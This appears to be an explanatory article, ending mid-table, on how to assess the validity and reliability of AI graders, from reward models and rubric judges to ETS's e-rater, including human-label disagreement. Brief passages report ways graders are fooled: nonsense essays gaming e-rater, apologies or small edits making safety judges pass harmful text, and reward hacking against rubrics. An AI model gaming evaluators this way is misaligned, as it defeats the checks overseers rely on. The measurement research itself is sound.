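# Validity and reliability of model-based graders used to evaluate AI systems

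## What a model-based grader is, and what validity and reliability mean

A model-based grader is a trained model that scores another system's responses. Researchers use them to compare chatbots, label data and supply the reward signal when training new models. A grader's score can also determine whether a response passes a check before deployment. The grader may be a small network that imitates teachers' essay marks, or a large general-purpose language model given written instructions. Specialists in educational testing have long asked whether a score is reliable, meaning that the same work would get the same score again, and whether it is valid, meaning that it supports the conclusion people draw from it.

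Some answers don't need a model-based grader, because a short program can compare a multiple-choice letter with the key or run code against tests. Such a program cannot grade a travel blog post about Hawaii. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes that task in MT-bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups. Most of the questions have no reference answer, and older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, work badly on them because two good posts may have few words in common. Closed questions also miss much of what users notice. Zheng and colleagues observed that users strongly preferred chat models to the untuned models underneath, while scores on standard benchmarks barely distinguished the two. Human raters can distinguish them, but they are slow and expensive. The team therefore used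 GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest language model, as the grader and compared its verdicts with about 3,000 votes each from experts and the public.

### From a response to a score

As a running example, suppose a parent asks two chatbots whether she can give aspirin to her six-year-old, who has chickenpox and a fever. The correct answer is no, because taking aspirin during a viral infection raises a child's risk of Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that damages the brain and liver. The first chatbot replies that it is probably best to avoid aspirin, which has in rare cases led to Reye's syndrome, and that a pharmacist could say more. The second replies that aspirin is perfectly safe for the child, and that paracetamol will do if there is no aspirin in the house.

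A neural scorer learns from marks that people have already given. Its input is the text of the response, usually with the question. The network converts the words into numbers and combines them, layer by layer, into a list of numbers that represents the whole text. A last layer weights and adds these to give one score. During training the developer supplies many responses with their human marks, and an algorithm adjusts the network to shrink the squared difference between output and mark. If a teacher gave 4 and the network outputs 3.2, the error is 0.64. Afterwards the scorer marks new responses on the teachers' scale, with the teachers' habits included. (Earlier essay-scoring programs worked from features that engineers chose by hand, such as length or spelling errors.)

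A reward model learns from choices instead of marks. Annotators see two responses to the same question and pick the better one. The network gives each response a single number, its reward r, and training ties the rewards to the choices through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

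Suppose the cautious reply about aspirin has a reward of 2.0 and the flat one has a reward of 1.0. The difference is 1.0, so the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that an annotator picks the cautious reply. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice, which is 0.31 if she picked the cautious reply and 1.31 if she picked the other. The algorithm adjusts the network to reduce this penalty over many pairs. Once trained, the model takes one response at a time and gives it a single reward. A reward of 2.0 means nothing on its own, because the formula uses only the differences between rewards, and adding 100 to every reward would leave every prediction unchanged.

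A prompted judge needs no training of its own. The evaluator writes a prompt containing instructions, the question, the response and a scale, and a general language model generates a score, often followed by an explanation. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, asked a judge for a rating from 1 to 10 and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. The prompt may also include a reference answer, which can make the judge much more accurate. On ten mathematics questions, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 marked a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgments with the ordinary prompt, in 6 when the prompt called for step-by-step reasoning, and in 3 when it supplied a reference solution. These rates come from a 2023 model and may not hold for newer ones, but the prompt is still part of the grader, so changing the prompt changes the grader.

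The judge's output is text, so software has to extract the score from it, and extraction can fail. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) reports losing 30 of 210 responses this way, including every response to two of the 15 questions. An average of the remaining scores therefore covers only 13 questions.

The judge can instead compare two responses. It receives the question and both answers and outputs "A", "B" or a tie, and a system's score is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Because many judges favour whichever answer comes first, Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison twice with the order swapped and declared a win only when the same answer won both times. The number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten systems to 4,950 for a hundred. Scoring each answer separately avoids this problem, but Zheng and colleagues warned that single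 scores may miss small differences between two answers and are likely to shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes.

A rubric verifier breaks the judgment up. For each question somebody writes a list of criteria with weights, and a judge decides criterion by criterion whether the response meets it. Gunjal and colleagues write the score as the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight:

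score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here w is a criterion's weight and c is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. A rubric for the aspirin question might have three criteria: the response tells the parent not to give aspirin (essential), it names a safer medicine (important), and it mentions Reye's syndrome (optional). The cautious reply meets the essential and optional criteria, so it scores (1.0 + 0.3) / 2.0 = 0.65. The flat reply meets only the important one, by naming paracetamol, so it scores 0.7 / 2.0 = 0.35. These scores rank the replies correctly, but it is debatable whether dangerous advice should get as much as 0.35.

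Penalties can change this. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the formula that gives undesirable properties negative weights. A response that avoids such a property earns the absolute value of its weight. Adding a fourth line, "states that aspirin is safe for the child", with weight −1.0 brings the total weight to 3.0. The cautious reply then rises to 2.3 / 3.0 = 0.77, and the flat reply falls to 0.7 / 3.0 = 0.23. A blank response would score 1.0 / 3.0 = 0.33 because it avoids the undesirable property.

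Combining a rubric's scores involves judgment, and researchers have tried to avoid setting the weights by hand. Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the whole list of criteria with their importance labels and asked for one overall rating. This worked better as a training signal than the fixed sum, though the sum is easier to inspect. Criteria with equal weights may still affect the total unequally. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), the default is to add or average the judge's raw scores, but the gap between the scores for a met and an unmet criterion can differ from one criterion to another. If meeting one criterion changes the judge's score by 0.9 and meeting another changes it by 0.3, the first counts three times as much, even if the rubric's author meant them to count equally.

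### Constructs and gold labels

Each of these procedures yields a number, and the construct is the quality that the number should measure, such as factual correctness, harmfulness or fluency. A construct is harder to define than to name. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) compared how "fluency" was defined in SummEval, a benchmark of machine-written summaries, and in three later papers that tested model judges on that benchmark. SummEval's annotators saw five summaries at once and rated whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical, on a scale from 1 to 5. One later paper asked its judge about grammar, spelling, punctuation and word choice on a three-point scale. Another kept the original definition but labelled the bottom of the scale "disfluency", a term for a disorder of speech. The third gave no definition. All three compared their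 judge's scores with the same human ratings from SummEval.

Chehbouni and colleagues use a four-level framework from political science to show where measurement goes wrong. The first level is the background concept with all its possible meanings, here "good medical advice". Researchers narrow it to a systematized concept, perhaps "factually correct and safe for this patient". The third level is the scoring procedure, which for a grader means the model, the prompt and any rubric. The fourth level is the scores themselves. A careless step at any level leaves the scores measuring something other than good medical advice.

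To check a grader, an evaluator compares its output with gold labels, which are the verdicts the evaluator treats as correct. These usually come from human experts, who make mistakes and disagree. Zhu avoided this problem by assembling the answers from prepared sentences, so he knew which checklist items each answer contained. Mahmoud and colleagues instead used the joint verdict of three frontier models, which they describe as a stronger reference but not as the truth. Error rates measured against different kinds of gold labels are therefore not directly comparable.

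### Reliability

Livingston (2018), in *Test Reliability*, defines reliability as the extent to which scores are consistent across occasions of testing, editions of the test, or raters who score the responses. *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014), a chapter from the American Educational Research Association's testing standards, likewise counts variation between qualified raters as measurement error. The general idea is to repeat the measurement under somewhat different incidental conditions and see how much the scores change.

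The investigator chooses which conditions to vary, and Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, stress that no choice is universally correct. The right choice depends on how people will use the scores. For a prompted judge, one could rerun the same prompt, reword it, or replace the model. A judge may give the same scores on identical reruns and still shift by two points when somebody rephrases an instruction, so calling the judge reliable is not very informative without specifying what varied. Lee and Harris give the parallel case from testing. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether candidates would keep their rank on different questions on a different day. A coefficient computed from a single sitting leaves out the day as a source of error and is probably too high.

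In classical test theory, a person's "true score" is the average of the scores they would get over many replications. The name misleads newcomers because this average is not the person's real standing on the construct. If every replication contains the same mistake, the average contains it too.

### Validity, and a grader that rewards confidence

An evaluator might use a model to score the factual correctness of medical advice from 1 to 10, unaware that the model gives high scores to a confident tone. The model might give a cautious, correct reply about aspirin a 6 and a confident, dangerous one a 9, and repeat those scores in each of a hundred runs. This grader would be reliable, at least over reruns, but it would not be a valid measure of correctness.

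Repeating the grading would not expose the judge's preference for confident responses, however many times it was done. Lee and Harris explain that a systematic influence from outside the construct, such as rater bias, threatens validity but rarely plays any part in estimates of reliability. In some models, if the variance from such a bias is included in a reliability coefficient, it counts as part of the true-score variance and raises the coefficient. The judge's preference separates responses from one another consistently, and the coefficient is higher when responses are separated consistently.

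Validity is how far evidence supports a stated interpretation and use of the scores. Most later work builds on the account of Samuel Messick, a psychologist at Educational Testing Service. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) names two threats to validity that operate in every assessment.

Construct underrepresentation occurs when an assessment leaves out an important part of what it is meant to measure. The three-line rubric for aspirin has no line on when to see a doctor, so a reply that omits this advice loses no points. Mahmoud and colleagues found an example when they trained a model against rubrics. Judges who had the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's replies were more complete but less factually correct, and the rubric mainly measured the improvement.

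Construct-irrelevant variance is the opposite fault, in which scores respond to something outside the construct. Messick calls this "excess reliable variance", which fits the judge that favors a confident tone. He distinguishes irrelevant difficulty, as when pupils who know the science lose marks on a science test because they read slowly, from irrelevant easiness, as when a clue in the format lets some candidates score well without the skill. With this judge, cautious writers face irrelevant difficulty and bold writers benefit from irrelevant easiness. The same grader can also have the other fault, construct underrepresentation.

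Messick acknowledged that what counts as irrelevant is open to argument. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of a broader "mathematical power". Similarly, a firm tone should not affect a score for factual correctness, but some firmness is part of the quality of advice that a worried parent can act on. The evaluator therefore has to state the construct before anyone can call the judge biased.

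Writers on AI graders do not always distinguish validity from reliability. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats "judgment validity", measured by accuracy and agreement, as one of four components of reliability. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, split reliability into alignment with human ratings and stability when the prompt changes. These definitions are workable, but a reader who sees a judge described as reliable must check whether anyone compared its scores with something outside the judge. Even then, the comparison is only part of the evidence for validity. Messick held that no simple correlation between scores and a criterion can fulfil the role of validity, and Chehbouni and colleagues report that early studies of judges relied primarily on correlations with human ratings.

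### The same grader in two uses

Messick also insisted that validity is a property of what scores mean, not of the test itself. *LLJ Cards* (2026) applies this idea to judges, calling a measurement valid when one can meaningfully interpret its scores in relation to the defined concept. The usual definition in testing also makes the proposed use part of validity. Critics object that what a score means and whether to act on it are separate questions. Shepard (2016) defends the joint definition, arguing that designers build a test for a context of use, so validators must ask whether it is adequate for that purpose. Her position seems stronger for graders, because the same scores can be good enough for one decision and misleading for another.

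Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, check short science answers against ten-item checklists. On the 180 answers with usable output, the model's totals correlated at 0.92 with the gold totals, which suggests it ranks responses well. But almost all its errors raised its totals. It credited 10.4% of the items that were absent and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. The same pass mark therefore lets through more responses on the model's scores than on the gold scores.

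If those rates applied to two hypothetical models whose answers actually contain 50% and 80% of the required items, the judge would credit them with about 55% and 82%. The judge would rank the models correctly, but with a pass mark of 54%, the weaker model would pass when it should have failed. The ranking also depends on the assumption that the judge errs at the same rates for both models, which would be false if one model's wrong answers looked especially plausible.

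The confident-tone judge breaks it too. If its scores also depend partly on correctness, it might still rank two versions of one chatbot that write in the same style, but it cannot rank a blunt chatbot against a cautious one. With a pass mark of 8, the advice to give the child aspirin passes and the warning fails.

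## From explicit features to end-to-end scoring

Engineers who built older essay scorers had to choose every feature the program would measure, and they could publish the list. The list is useful evidence about validity because experts can compare it with the construct before the program scores any essays. A model-based judge may reward a confident tone even though its developers never chose that feature and no part of the model is labeled "confidence".

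### How e-rater scores an essay

Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation that runs the GRE and TOEFL exams, has used a program called e-rater to score essays since 1999. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, describe a version with ten features. Four are rates of errors in grammar, usage, mechanics and style. For each, the program adds one to the number of errors, divides by the number of words and takes the logarithm. A 300-word essay with two grammar errors has a rate of 3/300, or 0.01, before the logarithm. (Adding one makes the statistics better behaved, but it also means that a flawless 300-word essay gets a lower error rate than a flawless 150-word one.)

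Two features describe structure. Software labels parts of the essay as introduction, thesis, main point, supporting idea or conclusion. The organisation feature measures how far the essay falls short of a five-paragraph model with an introduction, three main points that each have a supporting idea, and a conclusion. A fourth main point does not improve this measure. The development feature is the average length of the labelled parts.

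Another two features measure how rare and how long the words are. The last two compare the essay's vocabulary with that of essays on the same topic that people have already marked from 1 to 6. For this comparison, each word in the essay gets a weight:

weight = (F / Fmax) × log(N / n)

F is the number of times the word occurs in the essay, Fmax is the count for the essay's most frequent word, N is the number of training essays, and n is the number of training essays that contain the word. A word that appears in every training essay gets a weight of zero. One feature records which of the six score levels has the vocabulary most similar to the essay's, and the other records how similar the essay is to those at the top level.

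The program then expresses each feature as a number of standard deviations above or below the average, z, and combines them:

score = a + b(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀)

The weights w add up to 1, and the constants a and b give the scores the same average and spread as a human rater's. Anyone can see how much each feature contributes. An earlier paper, *Automated Essay Scoring With E-rater V.2.0* (Attali and Burstein, 2004), fitted weights to human scores for a slightly different set of features. On average, five-paragraph structure received 26% of the weight and grammar errors 6%. An essay one standard deviation better than average on structure therefore gains 0.26 in the weighted sum, compared with 0.06 for grammar.

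A writing teacher might object that this structure is not worth four times as much as grammar, and ETS could change the weights in response. Bennett and Ben-Simon (2005) had ten writing experts suggest weights for e-rater's features. Letting experts set the weights need not make the scores less accurate, since Attali and Burstein repeatedly found that other weights worked about as well as the statistically optimal ones.

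Without such control, the weights depend on whatever predicts human marks. Ben-Simon and Bennett, in *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, complained that developers usually chose features with no clear theoretical link to good writing and combined them by statistics alone. Essay length is the clearest example. Attali and Burstein found that word count correlated with human scores at 0.71 to 0.83 across ten testing programmes. It was also more consistent across two essays by the same student than a single human rater's marks were (0.56 against 0.50). A program that only counted words would therefore look reliable and agree with human raters almost as well as they agree with each other. But it would not be a valid measure of writing, so Attali and Burstein concluded that agreement was not enough and that validation also had to examine how the program produces its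 scores.

### Readable features can be poor proxies

Ellis Page, who developed automated essay scoring in the 1960s, distinguished the qualities that interest a teacher from the approximations that a computer can measure. For example, the proportion of uncommon words in an essay approximates good diction. This measure is easy to understand, but a writer can use uncommon words badly.

*The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) describes a program that Perelman and three students wrote in 2014 to exploit this gap. Given one to three keywords, it generated meaningless essays with long, rare words. Perelman submitted 38 of them to ETS's practice site for the GRE, where e-rater gave 16 the top score of 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long. The team had worked largely from Attali and Burstein's published description of the features.

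ETS responded by building a detector. In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) trained a classifier that separated Babel-generated essays from genuine ones without error in their data. When they ran it on 434,656 essays from real tests, it flagged 76, all of which human experts had already scored 1 or declared unscorable. The researchers thought it unlikely that any student would produce such incoherent text in an exam, but conceded that developers would not foresee every weakness.

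Perelman replied that the detector solves a problem that does not exist, because no candidate can run his generator in the exam room. Candidates can, however, memorise long words and pad their essays. Evidence on whether this raises scores is limited. In an experiment that both sides cite, Bejar and colleagues (2014) replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer and rarer synonyms. Cahill and colleagues report that 80 to 90% of the scores did not change, but Perelman points out that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay.

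The nonsense essays are weak evidence about the scores of ordinary candidates. Attali and Burstein had two essays from each of almost 2,000 school students. The correlation between e-rater's score on one essay and a human's score on the other was 0.51. Dividing this by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, 0.60 for e-rater and 0.50 for the human rater, gives an estimated correlation of 0.93 between what the two methods measure consistently. Students who are trying to write well tend to produce structure, vocabulary and length together, so e-rater's features can track quality without measuring meaning. The features stop tracking quality when a writer aims for them directly. This problem was predictable from the 2006 feature list, which includes nothing about whether the essay makes sense.

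### The evidence that disappears with the features

A neural scorer has no such list of features because it learns its own from the marked essays. *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (Hua, 2026) traces this change in essay scoring and notes that early neural systems agreed with human raters better than feature-based ones did. They could also respond to meaning in ways that a count of rare words cannot. A neural scorer may well be more valid than e-rater, but its developer has fewer ways to show that it is.

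With end-to-end scoring, evaluators can no longer compare a grader's explicit features with the construct it is meant to measure. A doctor reading the specification of a feature-based grader for medical advice could notice that it doesn't measure whether a drug is safe for a child. With a prompted judge, she can read the instruction to consider safety, but she can't tell from it whether safety affects the score. Evaluators also lose the feature weights, so they can't directly see how much tone counts relative to correctness.

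End-to-end scoring also makes it difficult to remove one part of the grader and see what it contributes. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) could do this in *ArguLens* because their essay scorer uses 31 explicit features. They measured agreement with human marks by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.76 without the seven features that describe the essay's argument, such as the number of claims, and 0.81 with them. People had labelled the arguments in these essays, so the gain may be smaller when software does the labelling. An end-to-end scorer has no component that corresponds to "argument", so an investigator has to edit the essays instead or try to explain the scores afterwards.

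Explicit features do not guarantee any of this evidence. The version of e-rater just before V.2.0 selected 8 to 12 features from about 50, separately for each essay topic. A feature could raise the score on one topic and lower it on another, which is partly why Attali and Burstein cut the number of features. Wang and colleagues' scorer combines its 31 features through a large set of decision trees, which is harder to interpret than ten weights.

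It is unclear whether a judge's written explanation can replace the explicit features lost in end-to-end scoring. Chehbouni and colleagues found that studies of these explanations had checked whether they were coherent or stable, but not whether they reflected how the model arrived at the score. A rubric is a better substitute because an expert can read the criteria and notice an omission. However, it does not show how the judge decides that a reply has met a criterion, and a confident tone could influence each of those decisions.

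### Kane's chain of inferences

Once the explicit features are gone, the evaluator needs to know what evidence could replace them. Michael Kane, an American specialist in educational measurement, developed a method for identifying that evidence, beginning with *An Argument-Based Approach to Validity* (1992). The user of a test writes down each inference that leads from a person's response to a decision, then tests the assumptions behind it, starting with the most doubtful. There are usually four inferences, called scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision, and a failure in any one of them undermines the conclusion, however strong the others are.

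Suppose a company wants to offer parents a medical chatbot. It collects the chatbot's replies to 200 questions, has a judge score each reply for correctness from 1 to 10, and plans to release the chatbot if the average is at least 8.

The scoring inference runs from a reply to its score and assumes that a reply scored 9 is more correct than one scored 6. For e-rater, part of the support for this assumption comes from inspecting the features and weights. The company needs doctors to label a sample of replies that includes confident mistakes and cautious correct answers, because a judge that rewards confidence would do well on a sample in which confidence and correctness go together. The company should also record how it obtained each score. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* includes "protocol auditability" in its definition of reliability, which covers whether software could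 read the judge's output and what the software did when it could not.

Generalisation means using the chatbot's average on these 200 questions to infer its average on all questions of the same kind, under any acceptable version of the grading procedure. E-rater has an advantage here because it can apply the same features and weights to every topic. A judge's scores might depend mainly on factual content for questions about drugs and mainly on tone for questions about sleep. The company therefore needs a second set of questions and several wordings of the judge's prompt, and it should check the judge against the doctors separately for each type of question.

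The next inference, extrapolation, is from the chatbot's answers to test questions to the advice that parents will get at home. Real parents leave out the child's age, ask follow-up questions and misread answers. Explicit features would help little here, so the company would need outside evidence, as developers of essay scorers have. Attali and Burstein knew of only two studies that compared automated essay scores with other measures of writing. Elliot (2001) found that a program's scores correlated with teachers' judgments and multiple-choice scores about as well as human scores did. Powers and colleagues (2002) found somewhat weaker correlations for e-rater than for human raters. The equivalent for the chatbot would be a medical review of real conversations, or a trial that records what parents decide to do after reading its advice.

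In deciding to release the chatbot, the company also assumes that an average of 8 is good enough. If 190 replies score 8.5 and ten dangerous ones score 1, the average is 8.1 and the chatbot passes, even though the judge scored every reply sensibly. The company needs evidence about the harm that wrong advice causes and about what parents would do without the chatbot. It probably also needs a separate limit on dangerous replies.

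### Thresholds for automated scoring

Testing organisations have turned these general demands into specific checks. Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, ask for five kinds of evidence:

- the scoring method suits the purpose of the assessment;
- its scores agree with human scores;
- they relate as expected to independent measures;
- they generalise across tasks and test forms;
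- their consequences are acceptable for the whole population and for subgroups.

*Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) summarises the best-known part of the framework, its thresholds for agreement. The quadratic weighted kappa or the correlation between machine and human scores should be at least 0.70, on the reasoning that a correlation of 0.70 corresponds to about half the variance in scores. Agreement should fall by less than 0.10 when the machine replaces one of two human raters, so if two people reach 0.80 with each other, the machine must exceed 0.70 with a person. The average machine score should differ from the average human score by less than 0.15 standard deviations, which is about 0.2 points for essays marked from 1 to 6 with a standard deviation of 1.3.

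A grader can meet these thresholds and still poorly predict a response's true human score, meaning the average over many raters. Casabianca and colleagues observed a test item with a kappa of 0.86 and a mean difference of only 0.01, but using the machine's scores to predict true human scores reduced the error by just 25% compared with guessing the overall mean for every response.

Evaluators of AI systems should be careful about borrowing these thresholds. Williamson and colleagues wrote their specific guidelines for automated scores that complement human scores in high-stakes tests, whereas a judge often works alone. The thresholds can also conflict on subjective tasks. If two people agree at only 0.65 and the judge agrees with them at 0.62, the judge fails the first threshold but easily passes the second. In that case, evaluators should examine the human ratings before rejecting the judge.

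Subgroup checks matter because an acceptable average difference can hide large differences in opposite directions. Perelman cites research by ETS staff in which e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China 0.60 standard deviations higher than human raters did, four times the overall limit, and scored African American candidates lower than human raters did. E-rater's feature list at least offered possible causes to investigate. Perelman noted that e-rater missed many errors with articles such as "the", which may favour Mandarin speakers, but was good at detecting non-standard verb forms. The ETS researchers suggested that some Chinese candidates had memorised well-written passages that human raters recognised as off topic. Someone who found a similar gap in a neural scorer would have no feature list to help generate such hypotheses. In an AI evaluation, the subgroups should include the systems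 under comparison, because a judge that overrates blunt chatbots and underrates cautious ones may look unbiased on average.

Independent measures are necessary because the human scores may be wrong. Randy Bennett and Isaac Bejar made this point in a 1998 article on automated scoring, subtitled "It's not only the scoring". According to Attali and Burstein, Bennett and Bejar warned that human raters are highly fallible, especially with essays, and that tuning a program to match them may make it worse. The subtitle also applies to the medical chatbot, because the choice of questions matters as well as the grading. If all 200 questions were easy, even a perfect grader could not show whether the chatbot was safe on difficult ones.

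### Four assumptions about judges

Chehbouni and colleagues examined well-known papers on judges and identified four assumptions behind their use: that judges can stand in for human raters, that they are capable evaluators, that they scale, and that they are cheap. Many of the objections to these assumptions apply equally to the methods that judges replaced, so those objections are not reasons to return to the older methods.

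The objection to the first assumption is largely about the human ratings. A correlation with them means little unless they are sound, and Chehbouni and colleagues cite Howcroft and colleagues, whose review of twenty years of human evaluation of generated text found undefined criteria and vague instructions. The objection also applies to essay scorers and word-overlap measures, since their developers validated them against human ratings too. It is a reason to collect better human ratings and to be suspicious of high correlations, which Elangovan and colleagues showed can be artificially inflated when the human raters are very uncertain.

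Judges compare less favourably with human raters on capability. They often substitute their own interpretation of a criterion for the one in the prompt and confuse qualities such as fluency and relevance. Human raters do similar things, but they would not usually make the mistakes that researchers have found in safety judges, which decide whether a response is harmful. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that adding an apology to unsafe text could lead a judge to call it harmless, and Eiras and colleagues caused judges to misclassify up to 100% of harmful outputs by making small changes to them. These failures are a good reason to keep human raters for high-stakes uses, but they do not justify preferring explicit features, given how e-rater scored the nonsense essays.

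The objections to scaling are the most specific to judges. The same model, or a close relative, may now generate a system's training data and then grade the system. Li and colleagues found that judges favour systems connected to them in this way. E-rater has no such connection to the students whose essays it scores. A judge's own training data may also have included popular benchmarks, although Chehbouni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has thoroughly investigated how much this inflates the judge's measured performance. Other problems with scale also occur when people do the grading. On Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on votes from the public, Singh and colleagues found that some companies had better access to data and that participants could disclose results selectively.

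Chehbouni and colleagues accept that judges are generally cheaper than people but argue that researchers ignore the wider harms. They compare judges to Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where researchers pay workers for small tasks. Researchers first praised it as cheap and scalable, and later found declining data quality and severe criticism of the pay. Human ratings can therefore have hidden problems too. Among the harms that the paper attributes to judges, social bias makes scores less accurate, while lost income for such workers and energy use are ethical concerns that do not affect accuracy. Ye and colleagues found that judges' verdicts shifted when a text contained markers of identity. Human raters may have the same bias, and e-rater's scores for African American candidates suggest that explicit features do not prevent it. An evaluator can check a judge for this bias by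 changing the marker and having it grade the same reply again, whereas a human rater may remember the first version.

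## Human ratings as the standard of comparison

When doctors check the medical chatbot's judge, the accuracy they measure depends partly on how they produced their own labels. To produce a single gold label such as "this reply is safe", several people rate the reply following written instructions, and a rule combines their answers.

### How raters' answers become a gold label

The evaluator first decides whose ratings to use. Paediatricians can judge whether advice about aspirin is correct, but parents are better judges of whether they would understand it. If only one group rates the advice, the labels don't record how the other would have rated it.

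The evaluator then writes a rubric and trains the raters on practice replies, usually discussing the ones they marked differently. Training raises agreement, but some of that agreement comes from raters following a convention they were taught. If the trainer tells everyone to ignore tone, the labels will not show that half the doctors found a reply's tone alarming. Evaluators may also drop raters who do badly on the practice replies, which removes careful raters who disagree as well as careless ones.

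Next, two or more raters mark each reply without seeing each other's marks, so that a junior doctor cannot defer to a senior one. Two raters are often too few to reveal a dispute. If 60% of doctors would call a reply safe, two doctors chosen at random will agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), and the reply will then look uncontroversial.

When the two raters disagree, a third person often adjudicates. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, argue that the adjudicator's label is just another expert's opinion, since a different adjudicator might have chosen the other label. For the reply that 60% of doctors would call safe, two doctors and an adjudicator from the same pool would produce the label "unsafe" 35% of the time, the same rate as a majority vote of three doctors. An adjudicator who looks up the medical evidence should do better.

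Finally, the evaluator aggregates the answers, most often by majority vote. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes methods, going back to 1979, that estimate the true labels and each rater's reliability together and give more weight to reliable raters. A later extension also estimates each item's difficulty. These methods help when some raters are more careful than others, but they still assume that every item has one true label.

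### Scoring a grader against a 3–2 vote

If three of five doctors call a reply safe, a majority vote labels it "safe", just as it would if all five had agreed. Elangovan and colleagues calculate how this affects accuracy. If a share p of experts would choose the majority label, another expert from the same population has an expected accuracy of p. On replies where p is 0.6, she will score about 60% however competent she is, and her chance of matching at least 80 of 100 labels is about 1 in 60,000. Where p is 0.9, that chance is 99%. Someone who flips a coin scores about 50% in both cases, so accuracy on the contested replies barely distinguishes an expert from someone guessing at random.

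A 3–2 vote is only a rough estimate of p, the share of all doctors who would call a reply safe. Even if p is 80%, five doctors chosen at random would split 3–2 in favour of "safe" about 20% of the time.

The prediction held for 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled independently. Elangovan and colleagues compared three other radiologists' labels with the majority label of the five. The three averaged 95% accuracy where the five had agreed and 63% where they had split 3–2. The researchers also tested several AI models on the same X-rays. In detecting support devices, the radiologists had an F1 score (which combines missed findings and false alarms, with 1 as perfect) of 0.98 on the unanimous cases, and two of the leading models scored more than 0.22 lower. On the 3–2 cases, the radiologists scored 0.72 and the models about 0.76. An average over all the X-rays would hide how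 much worse the models were on the unanimous cases, so the researchers recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement, and this recommendation applies equally to evaluations of model-based judges.

### Three causes of disagreement

A vote count does not show why the raters disagreed. One doctor may have made an error, such as misreading "avoid aspirin" as "give aspirin". A criterion that requires the reply to tell the parent not to give aspirin may be ambiguous about whether "probably best to avoid aspirin" is enough. The doctors may also read everything correctly and still differ, because one thinks a feverish child with chickenpox should see a doctor that day and another thinks a pharmacist's advice is enough.

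Random errors do limited damage to a grader trained on the labels because they largely average out over many examples, but the grader learns errors that most raters share. When an evaluator uses the labels to check graders, random errors lower the measured accuracy of every grader. They therefore do less harm when the evaluator is choosing between graders than when estimating how often a chatbot gives unsafe advice.

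When a criterion is ambiguous, a grader trained on its labels learns a mixture of readings. A grader can also look wrong for choosing the same reading as two of the five doctors. The criterion should be rewritten, since collecting more labels would only give a more precise measure of how people disagree about its wording.

When doctors legitimately disagree, a grader trained on their majority labels learns to score the majority's tolerance for risk as correct. A different group of doctors might produce a different majority without anyone having made a mistake. The evaluator should therefore keep the individual ratings or state whose judgment the label represents.

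An evaluator can tell these causes apart by giving the same raters the same reply some weeks later, which exposes careless errors, and then clarifying the criterion and collecting new ratings. Disagreement that remains after both steps is more likely to be legitimate.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, studied why physicians disagree, using 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. HealthBench is a set of health conversations for testing AI systems, and the physicians decided whether replies met particular criteria. Usually only two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variance in the verdicts, so consistently lenient or strict physicians were not the main reason. The criterion accounted for 15.8%. The other 81.8% includes real differences between good and bad replies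 as well as disagreement, because the statistical model had no term for the individual reply.

For some cases, a separate group of physicians had recorded what kind of uncertainty each conversation contained. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55. Genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect, perhaps because doctors can agree that a good reply should admit it. Conversations with more context and clearer wording might therefore reduce disagreement, but probably not by much, because these categories of uncertainty explained only about 3% of its variance.

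### When two labels are defensible

Most rating tasks force raters to choose one label even when they think two are reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, show that this can lead an evaluator to choose the wrong judge. They propose response sets instead, in which raters select every label they consider reasonable.

Suppose five doctors rate the cautious reply about aspirin. Some worry that "probably" leaves the parent too much room to give the drug.

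| Doctor | Labels the doctor finds reasonable | Label under forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe | safe |
| 2 | safe | safe |
| 3 | safe, unsafe | safe |
| 4 | safe, unsafe | unsafe |
| 5 | unsafe | unsafe |

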